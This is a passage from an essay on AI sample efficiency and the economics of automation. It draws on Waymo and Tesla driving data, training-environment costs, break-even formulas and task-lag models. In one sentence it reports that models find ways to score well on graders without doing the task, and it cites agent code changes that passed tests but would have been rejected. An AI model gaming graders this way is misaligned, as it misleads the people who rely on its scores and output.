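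Waymo's driverless mileage has grown quickly since 2025. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts the total at 127 million miles through September 2025, and it had more than doubled nine months later. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published in August, uses the round figure of 200 million, which Waymo's own dashboard had already passed. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). FutureSearch estimates that weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November.

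Even so, Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo drives about one in 10,000 of those miles. The time a machine needs to learn a job can be very different from the time that passes before it does a large share of the work.

### Are ten billion supervised miles enough?

Tesla has tried to learn from its customers' cars, which drive themselves while the owners watch, ready to take over. This costs Tesla almost nothing per mile and covers far more roads than a taxi fleet could. In 2016 Musk guessed that regulators around the world would want about 6 billion miles of driving. In January 2026 he wrote that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because of the long tail of rare situations.

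Tesla's customers have now passed Musk's number of 10 billion miles, more than 30 times Waymo's driverless total, but the article still describes the version in their cars as supervised. Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 10 million miles by December 2026, and Kothari couldn't tell whether that included miles with a supervisor.

A company may learn less from a supervised mile than from a driverless one. When an owner grabs the wheel, the recording shows that the person was worried, but the company has to guess whether the car would have hit anything. Most of the 10 billion miles are also ordinary driving, which a good system learned to handle long ago. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the plan to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla and so has an interest in saying this, but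 its own record gives the view some support.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and reached 10 million miles in about a year and a half, while Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million. But Tesla began with much better chips and learning methods than Google had in 2009, and Waymo had already shown that self-driving taxis could work. Tesla also runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

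### Is each new city quicker?

The time a trained self-driving system takes to launch in a new city roughly indicates how much more data it needs. Google announced in April 2016 that it would test in the Phoenix area, and the public could take driverless rides there four and a half years later. Waymo said in November 2025 that it would start driving in Tampa. Its service there began on 1 September 2026 and opened to everyone on 14 October, less than 11 months after the announcement.

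Waymo built most of its driving system during the Phoenix delay, so the two delays don't measure quite the same thing. Waymo also started small in Tampa, with dozens of cars in 50 square miles. But the delay still fell by a lot, from 54 months to 11, and Waymo now works on more than one city at a time. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 more American cities that the company lists as next.

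Maps account for some of the speed. Waymo surveys a city in detail before it offers rides. Its cars use the resulting map, which Waymo calls a powerful prior, so that the onboard computer can focus its processing on whatever has changed. A human taxi driver who moves to Tampa also has to learn the streets, but can earn fares on the first day by using a phone for directions.

Waymo also had to wait for permission to expand in California, and no learning algorithm would have shortened that wait. The state's regulator approved service in Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in mid-August, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The area in Waymo's filings then grew from five counties to 18.

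Progress can also go backwards. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and brought them back at the end of July. Hubbard found that weekly rides in California fell during that period, then reached a record in September.

### What the cars got wrong once there were thousands of them

Waymo discovered several failures only after it had put many driverless cars on the road. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake within minutes, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. Waymo recalled that software in 2024. It issued another recall that year after a car hit a telephone pole, and one in 2025 over gates and chains across roads. Each time, an update fixed all the cars, which no company can do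 with human drivers.

Self-driving cars have had more trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo stopped for one and then drove around the front of it. Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses that autumn, including several after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December.

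Stopped school buses are common, and a learner driver can get the rule for them from one sentence in the handbook. Waymo's cars had some version of the rule but didn't apply it at every angle or on every kind of street. The rare situations in this case were unusual versions of a common one, which may be typical. This suggests that counting situations, as the invented example does, makes the problem look simpler than it is.

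Waymo's cars failed in another way during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. They can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. With much of the city dark, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked streets. Each junction was manageable on its own, and a small fleet might have got through the evening without a noticeable problem.

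Remote help is still common. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 in which the remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about once every 200 miles, or perhaps every eight hours of city driving. If each stop took two minutes of a person's time, which is a guess, one person could look after about 240 moving cars on an average day, and far fewer in a power cut. So the cars already replace nearly all the human labour of driving, though they still need a few people to help with the strangest situations.

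The rate of remote help was the same as in the previous quarter, but reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove more miles. The collision rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6. California counts any contact as a collision, however slight. One quarter is too short to show a trend, but cars could get safer without needing less help, particularly if they stay safe by asking for it.

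### Practising what hardly ever happens

Waymo also runs its driving software in simulation, so it doesn't have to wait for each rare event to happen on the road. Some of this simulation uses a learned world model, like those in which game-playing programs practise. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, which nobody could safely stage a thousand times in real traffic.

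The simplest simulation replays a recording of a drive while the software controls the car. The other vehicles move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind doesn't slow down, and the software may learn that braking causes collisions. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles respond to the car, so the software can try braking, swerving or doing nothing, and learn which works best through reinforcement learning.

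There is too much driving for people to review, so an automated critic checks the millions of miles Waymo's fleet drives each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles, for problems ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. The hardest cases go to engineers. Waymo keeps the critic separate from the driving software so that the software isn't evaluating itself. In the car, another independent system checks each planned path against the laws of physics and the rules of the road before the car follows it.

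Even if the fleet meets a one-in-100-million event only once every 17 weeks, engineers can turn one recording into thousands of practice cases by varying the speed, weather and road layout. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real encounters the cars need to learn each situation. It helps less with finding situations they haven't learned, because the simulated drivers are only as strange as the simulator's makers or training data allow, and the critic can overlook a mistake it wasn't trained to recognise. For example, Waymo had already driven billions of simulated miles when its cars started passing stopped school buses.

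Waymo has also begun to use models that have learned from general images and text. Driving data alone can't easily prepare a car for a police officer waving traffic past a crash, since officers all wave differently, but these models can draw on what they have learned elsewhere about police, crashes and gestures. They are a step towards the kind of learner that Byrnes said nobody had, one with years of varied experience before it starts to drive. This approach may help more with rare situations than another 100 million miles of driving, though Waymo hasn't published a comparison.

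### Is the computer in the car too small?

The program that steers a self-driving car has to run on a computer that fits in the car and doesn't use too much power. The car can't wait for a distant data centre before it brakes, because at 30 miles an hour it travels 13 metres a second, and the connection might fail in a tunnel. Knoche thinks this limit on the computer is probably a main reason why self-driving cars need so much data.

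The computer in current Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion weights at half a byte each if the program needed memory for nothing else. The brain has about 4,700 times as many synapses. The Chinchilla law suggests that this difference might limit how well the car can learn to drive. The hardware limits the model's size, and more driving reduces only the error due to limited data, so no number of miles can bring the total error below a certain level. Near that level, the company needs more and more data to make up for a small model, whereas a person has an enormous brain and drives very little. On this view, Tesla and Waymo might need better hardware to finish learning rare situations, however much data they collect.

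The argument is plausible, but its numbers are rough. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to a weight, and most of a driver's brain is busy with things other than driving. The law's exponents come from text prediction rather than driving. A car can also get some of the benefit of a large model without running one on board. Waymo trains large "teacher" models in data centres and uses them to train the smaller "student" models that run in its cars.

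Waymo's safety record is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. With their current computers, its cars have about a twentieth as many serious crashes as human drivers would, so safe city driving can't require a model close to the size of a brain. The limit on model size might matter more when cars stop and ask for help. But a stopped car can wait a few seconds, and a much larger model in a data centre could answer some of the questions that people answer now.

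A direct test would be to train two cars on the same data, one with ten times the memory of the other, and count their failures. Neither company has published such a test. Without one, we can't tell from the billions of miles how much of the problem is slow learning and how much is too little memory in the car.

### Would other jobs take as long?

Driving must meet a higher safety standard than most work. Human drivers average one death per 92 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is 3.7 million hours of driving, or more than 1,800 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. No employer expects a bookkeeper to go that long between serious mistakes. Most of a bookkeeper's mistakes can also be reversed, and someone can check an invoice before paying it. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't have time to check each turn before the car makes it.

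The relevant date for other work depends on that difference. If a person reviews the work, a machine becomes useful at about the level Google's cars had reached in 2010, when they drove well but needed occasional help. If the machine has to work alone and its mistakes can kill someone, the relevant date is 2020 or later. The history of self-driving cars is therefore a better guide to automating anaesthetics or high-voltage electrical work than accounts or market research. Both dates may even apply within a single office, where drafting a contract is like the 2010 case and signing it without a lawyer's review is more like the later one.

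Most office software also runs in data centres, so it can use the largest models available, and a company can test a new version on old records without putting anyone at risk. Regulators seldom have to approve office software city by city. Work on self-driving cars also started earlier, so Google's engineers had to build a system that could recognise a pedestrian, whereas someone automating a job in 2026 starts with a model that has already learned most of what is in books. For these reasons, automating ordinary desk work will probably take less than the 11 years between Google's first self-driving project and its first public driverless service.

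But driving was also an unusually good candidate for automation. The controls are few, hundreds of millions of people drive in nearly the same way, and every mile produces a recording of what happened next. Bouchard's examples, private negotiations and unrecorded therapy sessions, have none of these advantages. A taxi company can also keep its driverless cars within a familiar area, while a small firm can't easily limit a general assistant to familiar tasks. The lag could be longer than it was for driving in work that is both dangerous and poorly recorded, such as repairing old electrical systems in houses.

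Money kept the driving projects going through the long period when the cars were good but not good enough. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Investors tolerated such losses because taxis could be a huge market, and they would be less patient with most other occupations.

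## When is it profitable to automate with an inefficient learner?

The size of the market matters for office work too. Even a machine that learns very inefficiently can be cheaper than people if it then does the job often enough.

Suppose that collecting data and training a machine costs *F*, running it costs *r* per task, and a person costs *w* per task. The machine saves *w* − *r* on each task, so automation pays once the number of tasks exceeds

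F / (w − r).

Suppose *F* is $50 million, *w* is $40 and *r* is $2. The machine then has to do about 1.3 million tasks to pay for itself. If better sample efficiency cut *F* a hundredfold, to $500,000, about 13,000 tasks would be enough.

The table gives the full cost per task, including a share of *F*, for four invented kinds of work. A person costs $40 per task in every case.

| Work | Tasks before the system is out of date | F = $50 million | F = $500,000 | F = $5,000 |
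|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard invoices, across the economy | 1 billion | $2.05 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| One type of insurance claim, across an industry | 200,000 | $252 | $4.50 | $2.03 |
| One firm's own approval procedure | 20,000 | $2,502 | $27 | $2.25 |
| One laboratory's procedure | 1,000 | $50,002 | $502 | $7 |

The hundredfold improvement in sample efficiency saves only five cents a task on standard invoices, but it makes automating the insurance claims and the approval procedure profitable. Common work is already worth automating with an inefficient learner, so better sample efficiency mainly matters for work that is rare, local or specific to one firm.

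The last column is realistic for any skill a model can learn from a manual in its input, because *F* is then little more than the cost of writing the manual. But the model has to read the manual for every task, which raises *r*. If that adds $1 a task, training the skill into the weights for $500,000 becomes cheaper only after 495,000 tasks.

Epoch AI notes that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls rapidly. This hardly matters in the first example, because even if running the model were free, the break-even point would only fall from 1.32 million tasks to 1.25 million. It matters much more for tasks that need a lot of computing. If *r* were $36, halving it would lower the break-even point from 12.5 million tasks to 2.3 million.

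### Why copying makes inefficiency affordable

An employer has to train every new worker separately, while a developer can train a machine once and copy it. If training a person costs $15,000 and training a machine costs $50 million, the machine costs about 3,300 times as much to train. But if its copies do the work of 100,000 people, the training costs only $500 per worker replaced. The employer also has to train replacements for workers who leave.

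On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines someone with a learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person would be old by the end and could still work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can pay to train a model on that much code, because the trained model will apply what it learned across billions of sessions.

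The developer doesn't receive the whole saving, however. If customers pay $10 for a task that costs $2 to run, the developer earns $8 per task and needs 6.25 million tasks to recover $50 million. It may also have to recover the money quickly, because competition limits how long it can charge that price. Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and thinks this is because rivals can train on a leading model's answers.

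### What does it cost to teach a model a skill?

The revenue of firms that sell expert knowledge to AI developers gives some idea of the real size of *F*. Mercor, one of the largest, recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write training material and mark models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from model developers, and about two-thirds went to the specialists. By June, revenue had grown to a rate of more than $2 billion a year, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

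Its competitor Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with such American firms.

These sums are small compared with wages. At $80,000 a worker, $2 billion pays 25,000 people for a year. The sums are also small compared with what developers spend on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

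Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise and a program grades each attempt. OpenAI, for example, bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent, according to SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter and collected some prices.

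Using an environment costs money too. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, writes 500,000 tokens each time, and costs $15 per million tokens to run. The computing then costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Their company sells training tasks, and they used this figure to argue that developers should pay more for good ones.

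| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One training task, with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing to train on one task | about $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

At these prices, *F* is $1.3 million to $2.5 million for a skill that takes one copied application and 500 tasks. If each use of the skill saves $38, the developer breaks even after 35,000 to 66,000 uses. Bookkeeping as a whole easily reaches that number, but one firm's approval procedure falls far short of it. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other developers too.

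Now suppose the model learns a hundred times as efficiently and needs only five tasks. *F* falls by a factor of only 8 to 40, to between $33,000 and $322,000, because the developer still has to buy the copied application. The break-even point becomes roughly 900 to 8,500 uses. A hundredfold improvement in sample efficiency would therefore make a big difference to rare work, but a smaller one than the first table implies.

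Good tasks also take time to make, even with plenty of money. People in the business told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work were hard. Graders usually need many revisions, because models find ways to score well without doing the task.

Mercor now sells to ordinary companies. Its chief executive argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that professional work requires knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company does it. Mercor builds a test from each customer's own work, and training starts from that test. The company expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so it is betting that *F* will be low enough for firm-specific work, though it also has a commercial interest in persuading customers of this.

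Testing adds to the cost of automation, because an employer needs to know how well a model does a task to judge whether automating it will be profitable. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public tests of AI systems to a standard list of 18,797 work tasks and found that the tests covered 924 of them, or about 5%. Developers also have private tests, but for most tasks an employer would first have to write one.

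### What if the work keeps changing?

A machine has to pay for itself before the work changes. If the work changes every *T* months and retraining takes *m* months, the firm can use each version for only *T* − *m* months. The number of tasks it needs each month is

F / ((w − r) × (T − m)),

where *F* is now the cost of each retraining. If *m* is as long as *T* or longer, each version is out of date before it is ready, and no number of tasks is enough. The table uses the same $40 and $2 as before, with six months for retraining.

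| Work changes every | Usable months | Tasks needed a month, F = $50 million | Tasks needed a month, F = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 | 73,000 | 730 |
| 12 months | 6 | 219,000 | 2,200 |
| 7 months | 1 | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| 6 months | 0 | Never pays | Never pays |

Faster training would help in the last row, where cheaper training alone doesn't. Much of the delay comes from waiting for enough examples of the new way of working, so a more efficient learner would shorten *m* as well as lower *F*. If retraining took two weeks and cost $500,000, work that changes every six months would be worth automating at about 2,400 tasks a month.

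The formula is too pessimistic when a change affects only part of the work, because the old version can keep doing the rest. Developers can also start early if they know what is coming, as with new tax rules, which governments usually announce months before they apply.

The formula is too optimistic about the *m* months of retraining. Someone has to do the work during that time, and the people who know how may have left. If the work changes once a year and retraining takes three months, the firm needs experienced staff for a quarter of the time. It might have to pay them all year, or hire expensive temporary workers, and either could use up the saving.

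### Errors and checking

Machines also cost more than *r* if someone has to check what they produce. Suppose the machine gets a share *p* of tasks right, a person checks each result at a cost of *c*, and then redoes the wrong ones from scratch. The saving per task is

pw − r − c.

If the machine is right 90% of the time and checking costs $8, the saving per task falls from $38 to $26, and the break-even point for a $50 million system rises to 1.9 million tasks. If it is right only half the time, the saving is $10 and the break-even point is 5 million. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the machine loses money even when it is always right.

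Some mistakes will get past the checker. If the machine leaves one more serious mistake per 1,000 tasks than a person would, and each costs $20,000, these mistakes add an average of $20 to the cost of a task. The saving then falls to $6 a task, and the machine has to do 8.3 million tasks to pay for itself. With two extra mistakes per 1,000, it never pays for itself.

These costs currently matter more than the price of running the models. None of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees, so an employer using them for similar work would still need people to check and correct their output. A firm can spend more on training to raise *p*, or more on people to catch the mistakes. Which is cheaper depends on how much data it takes to gain the last few percentage points of accuracy.

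### Why full automation costs so much more

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, calculated how accurate a system a firm should build when people do the rest of the task. They applied the calculation to 420 tasks in which workers look at something and classify it, such as inspecting X-ray images of luggage. The tasks came from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of which visual tasks were worth automating. That study had already found that computing costs rise sharply at very high accuracy.

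Li and colleagues measure the work in a task by how much uncertainty someone has to remove. With two equally likely answers, the uncertainty at the start is 0.69, on the same scale as a language model's loss. The task is finished when uncertainty is as low as a typical employee would leave it. The share of labour that a machine saves is

(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the machine leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty an employee leaves).

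If an employee would leave an uncertainty of 0.05 and the machine leaves 0.18, the machine saves about 80% of the work. This assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they remove. Experiments since the 1950s support this assumption for quick choices, where people take longer when there are more equally likely options.

The team fine-tuned image models of different sizes, with different amounts of data and training, to find out how much accuracy costs. They then estimated how much labour two systems would save.

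| Task | Small system | Medium system |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 possible answers | 35.1% | 75.1% |

The medium system used 100,000 images instead of 25,000, and about 100 times as much compute for training. On the simple task, the extra data and compute reduced the work left for people from 19.6% to 8.9%. A firm would stop improving the system when further improvement costs more than the labour it saves, which is often well short of full automation.

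The firm also has costs that don't depend on accuracy. Using figures from an IBM project, Li and colleagues estimate that a system costs $2.1 million to engineer and $295,000 a year to maintain, or about $3.5 million over five years. They assume the firm also collects new images and retrains the system six times a year. If a worker costs $80,000 a year and spends 3% of their time on a task, that task costs $12,000 over five years. The firm would need about 290 such workers to cover the engineering alone. A system that learned from a handful of images wouldn't reduce this engineering cost, though a firm that starts from a good general model today may need much less engineering.

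The team found that more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing when each has to build its own systems. The few that do automate are large, so they account for a good deal of employment. The work they automate accounts for 10.8% of all pay for visual work, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be permanent, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this much less when firms share systems. If one supplier serves a whole industry group, automation covers 96.7% of the pay. If one serves the entire economy, it covers 99.6%, and nearly all of that, 95.8%, is full automation. Spreading the costs over more users makes it worth paying for the last bit of accuracy.

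AI companies already sell language models to customers across the economy, so the shared case may be the better guide to common office work. The team treats sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit, because every firm would have to do a task in much the same way. Partial automation seems most likely to last where firms do the same task differently.

Machines can take over more of a task when it has fewer possible answers. If systems were shared across an industry group, machines would replace 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, because a typical decision has only a few possible answers. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks, identifying animals and counting populations. Each has more than 250 possible answers, and machines would save less than half of that time and fully automate neither task. Even if systems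 were shared across the whole economy, computer vision would replace work that accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, since most work isn't visual.

The calculation probably overstates how smoothly people and machines can divide a task. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which giving radiologists a machine's predictions didn't always make their diagnoses more accurate. Agarwal and two colleagues later found that it was best to automate the cases where the machine's predictions were confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the predictions for those cases added little, partly because they made less effort when a prediction looked confident. A firm that automates 80% of a task this way saves labour only if the machine can identify which 20% to pass on.

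### Who gains when machines learn from less data?

Tucker and colleagues distinguish two effects of better data efficiency. The access effect lets more organisations reach a given level of performance, which makes rare and firm-specific work profitable to automate. The performance effect gives every organisation better results from the data it already has.

Better sample efficiency may or may not help small firms catch up with large ones, depending on how it is achieved. Suppose a small firm has 1,000 examples of a task and a large one has a million. If general pretraining is worth 10,000 extra examples, the small firm now has the equivalent of 11 times as much data, while the large one has gained just 1%. But if a better algorithm makes every example worth ten, both gain tenfold and the large firm still has the equivalent of 1,000 times as much data.

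A large firm can also earn more from the same improvement. A system that raises sales by 5% adds $50 million a year in sales at a company that sells $1 billion, and $50,000 at one that sells $1 million. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they reach a high standard. If better data efficiency allows only one or two companies to reach that standard, the market could become more concentrated.

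### Which work would stay with people?

Copying does not help with a problem that comes up only once. Patel thinks even software engineering contains many such problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make their work more valuable.

How much work is like that depends on the jobs themselves, as Patel says, but employers can redesign jobs. Suppose 100 firms each have their own approval procedure and use it 20,000 times. With *F* at $50 million, automation is unprofitable for every firm. If they all adopt the same procedure, there are 2 million tasks, and each costs $27 instead of $40, so automation becomes profitable even though the machine learns no better than before. Firms have often changed their procedures to fit the software they bought, so they may do the same for AI.

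The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks developers should build on machines' strengths and worry less about making them learn as people do. That is good business advice for common work. Once revenue from a system has covered the cost of training it, its developer gains more by making it cheaper or more reliable, or by finding more customers, than by reducing the data needed to train it.

People may keep work that is too expensive to automate even if it rarely changes. The laboratory's procedure might stay the same for 20 years and still not be worth a $500,000 training run, because the laboratory uses it only 1,000 times. Rapid change has the same effect because it limits how many tasks a training run can be used for.

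Learning from instructions weakens both kinds of protection because it makes both *F* and *m* small. If the laboratory can explain its procedure in a few pages, a model may be able to do it the same day for a few dollars each time. The work that remains for people is rare or changes quickly, and is also hard to explain or check.

Some people hope that humans will keep a comparative advantage in fast learning even if machines become better at everything. Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 1,000 invoices or solve 20 unfamiliar problems, while a person can process 10 invoices or solve 2 problems. To solve one problem, the machine gives up processing 50 invoices, while the person gives up only 5. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to give the invoices to the machine and the problems to the person, although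 the machine is better at both.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If firms can buy unlimited machine time at $10 an hour, and the machine solves 20 problems an hour, each problem costs them 50 cents. A person who solves two an hour therefore can't charge more than $1 an hour. For the person to earn $40 an hour, machine time would have to cost at least $400 an hour.

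## How long do people keep an advantage in new work?

Firms keep inventing new kinds of work. People usually do it first, because machines have no examples to learn from. The amount of work this leaves for people depends on how fast new tasks appear and how long machines take to learn them.

### A race between new tasks and automation

*The Race between Man and Machine*, a 2018 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models the economy's tasks as a line from oldest to newest. Machines do the tasks up to a certain point and people do the rest, because people's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest tasks. Automation takes work from people by moving that point towards the newest tasks, while inventing new tasks extends the line and gives people more to do.

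In the model, when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. Firms then gain less from automating another task and more from inventing one that uses the cheaper labour, which slows automation. But if machines are cheap enough, this effect is too weak, and the economy ends up automating everything.

A simpler version gives rough numbers. Suppose the number of tasks grows at a rate *g*, and machines take over each task *L* years after it first appears, so *L* is the imitation lag. Machines then do every task that existed *L* years ago, which is a share e^(−gL) of today's tasks. People do the remaining

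1 − e^(−gL).

The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. If 60% of tasks were therefore less than 78 years old,

1 − e^(−78g) = 0.6, so g = ln(2.5) / 78 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2% a year.

| Imitation lag | Share of tasks people do | Growth in tasks needed for people to keep half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 44% | 1.4% a year |
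| 20 years | 21% | 3.5% a year |
| 10 years | 11% | 6.9% a year |
| 5 years | 6% | 14% a year |
| 1 year | 1% | 69% a year |

When the lag is short, people's share of tasks is roughly *g* times *L*, so halving the lag halves their share unless new tasks arrive twice as fast. AI might also make new tasks arrive faster. If they arrived five times as fast and the lag fell from ten years to two, people would still do 11% of tasks.

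The 1.2% is a loose estimate, because job titles are a poor guide to tasks. Social media manager is a new title, but much of the job is old work such as writing copy and answering complaints. Nurses use many new procedures under an old title. The formula also assumes that machines eventually learn everything, but people still do a lot of very old work, such as cutting hair. The 11% is therefore what would remain if machines caught up on all old work and stayed ten years behind on new work.

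### How much of the lag is slow learning?

Suppose a machine needs 50,000 examples of a new task, and workers produce 10,000 a year. Collecting the examples takes five years. If training takes another six months and firms take three years to adopt the result, the lag is 8.5 years and people do 9.5% of tasks.

A machine that learned a hundred times as efficiently would need only 500 examples, which workers would produce in 18 days. The lag would fall to about 3.5 years, and people's share to 4.1%. A second hundredfold improvement would hardly change either figure, because training and adoption account for nearly all of the remaining lag.

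### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts tasks, but workers care about pay. If each new task were worth three times as much as an old one, then with a ten-year lag people would do 11% of the tasks, and those tasks would make up 27% of the total value.

Prices and demand could change their share even more. Suppose buyers spend the same amount on every task, and then the tasks machines do become 90% cheaper. If buyers still want the same quantity of everything, the 11% of tasks that people do will account for 55% of spending. If buyers switch to the cheaper tasks, people's share will be smaller. Pay also depends on how many workers compete for the remaining tasks and on how much it would cost to have machines do them.

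People don't always do new tasks first, either. Waymo's automated critic checks millions of miles of driving a week, which no human team ever did. If machines do a share *m* of new tasks from the start, people's share falls to

(1 − m) × (1 − e^(−gL)).

With a ten-year lag and half of new tasks going straight to machines, people would do 5.5%. A machine that can learn from a manual can start on a new task as soon as someone writes the manual, so *m* may grow as models get better at using instructions.

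### How long have machines taken to catch up?

Lags are easiest to measure on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, because each has a release date and many include a human score for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Machines matched the human score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | June 2016 | January 2018 | 19 months |
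| SuperGLUE | Solve varied language problems | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 months |

The ARC-AGI-3 date is for the setup that preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. It has no comparable human score because no one person knows all those fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

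According to the formula, a six-month lag would leave people with 0.6% of tasks. But benchmark lags are much shorter than lags at work, partly because they are counted only from when the benchmark exists. People could recognise dogs long before 2010, but the five-year lag for ImageNet began only after someone had collected a million labelled photographs and written a scoring rule. With new work, someone first has to notice the task, gather examples and write a test. When Mercor mapped the economy, it found public tests for only about 5% of work tasks.

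Passing a test also doesn't make the work usable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. But on one such benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests, according to METR's *Notes* (2026). An agent that passes 70% of the tests might therefore produce an acceptable change only 35% of the time.

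Real work is also messier than test questions. METR rates tasks by how long people take to do them, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares estimates based on these tests with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from tests were 33 times those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those for Google's.

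These ratios can be converted into a time lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the task length in METR's original chart doubled every four months. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be about 20 months behind the tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world task length has grown more slowly than the projections, which would make the lag longer. However, Naam's test-based figures are extrapolated from a capability index, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation.

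The lag may be longest for work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models on more open-ended tasks for METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks lack the automatic tests that reinforcement learning relies on.

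Whole occupations have taken longer to automate. Google took 11 years to go from its first self-driving project to a public driverless service, and a lag of that length would leave people with 12% of tasks. Automatic telephone exchanges entered service in 1892, but the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978. An 86-year lag would leave people with 64% of tasks. The company had to replace expensive equipment in one town after another, and slow learning played no part in the delay because the exchanges didn't learn.

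Software spreads faster than telephone equipment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers were using generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But a worker who uses a chatbot still has a job, and the lag in the formula ends only when a machine does the task instead of the worker.

### Are experienced workers holding up better than beginners?

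American payroll records suggest that beginners are doing worse than their older colleagues, even though beginners should have a lot to offer if people's advantage lies in learning quickly.

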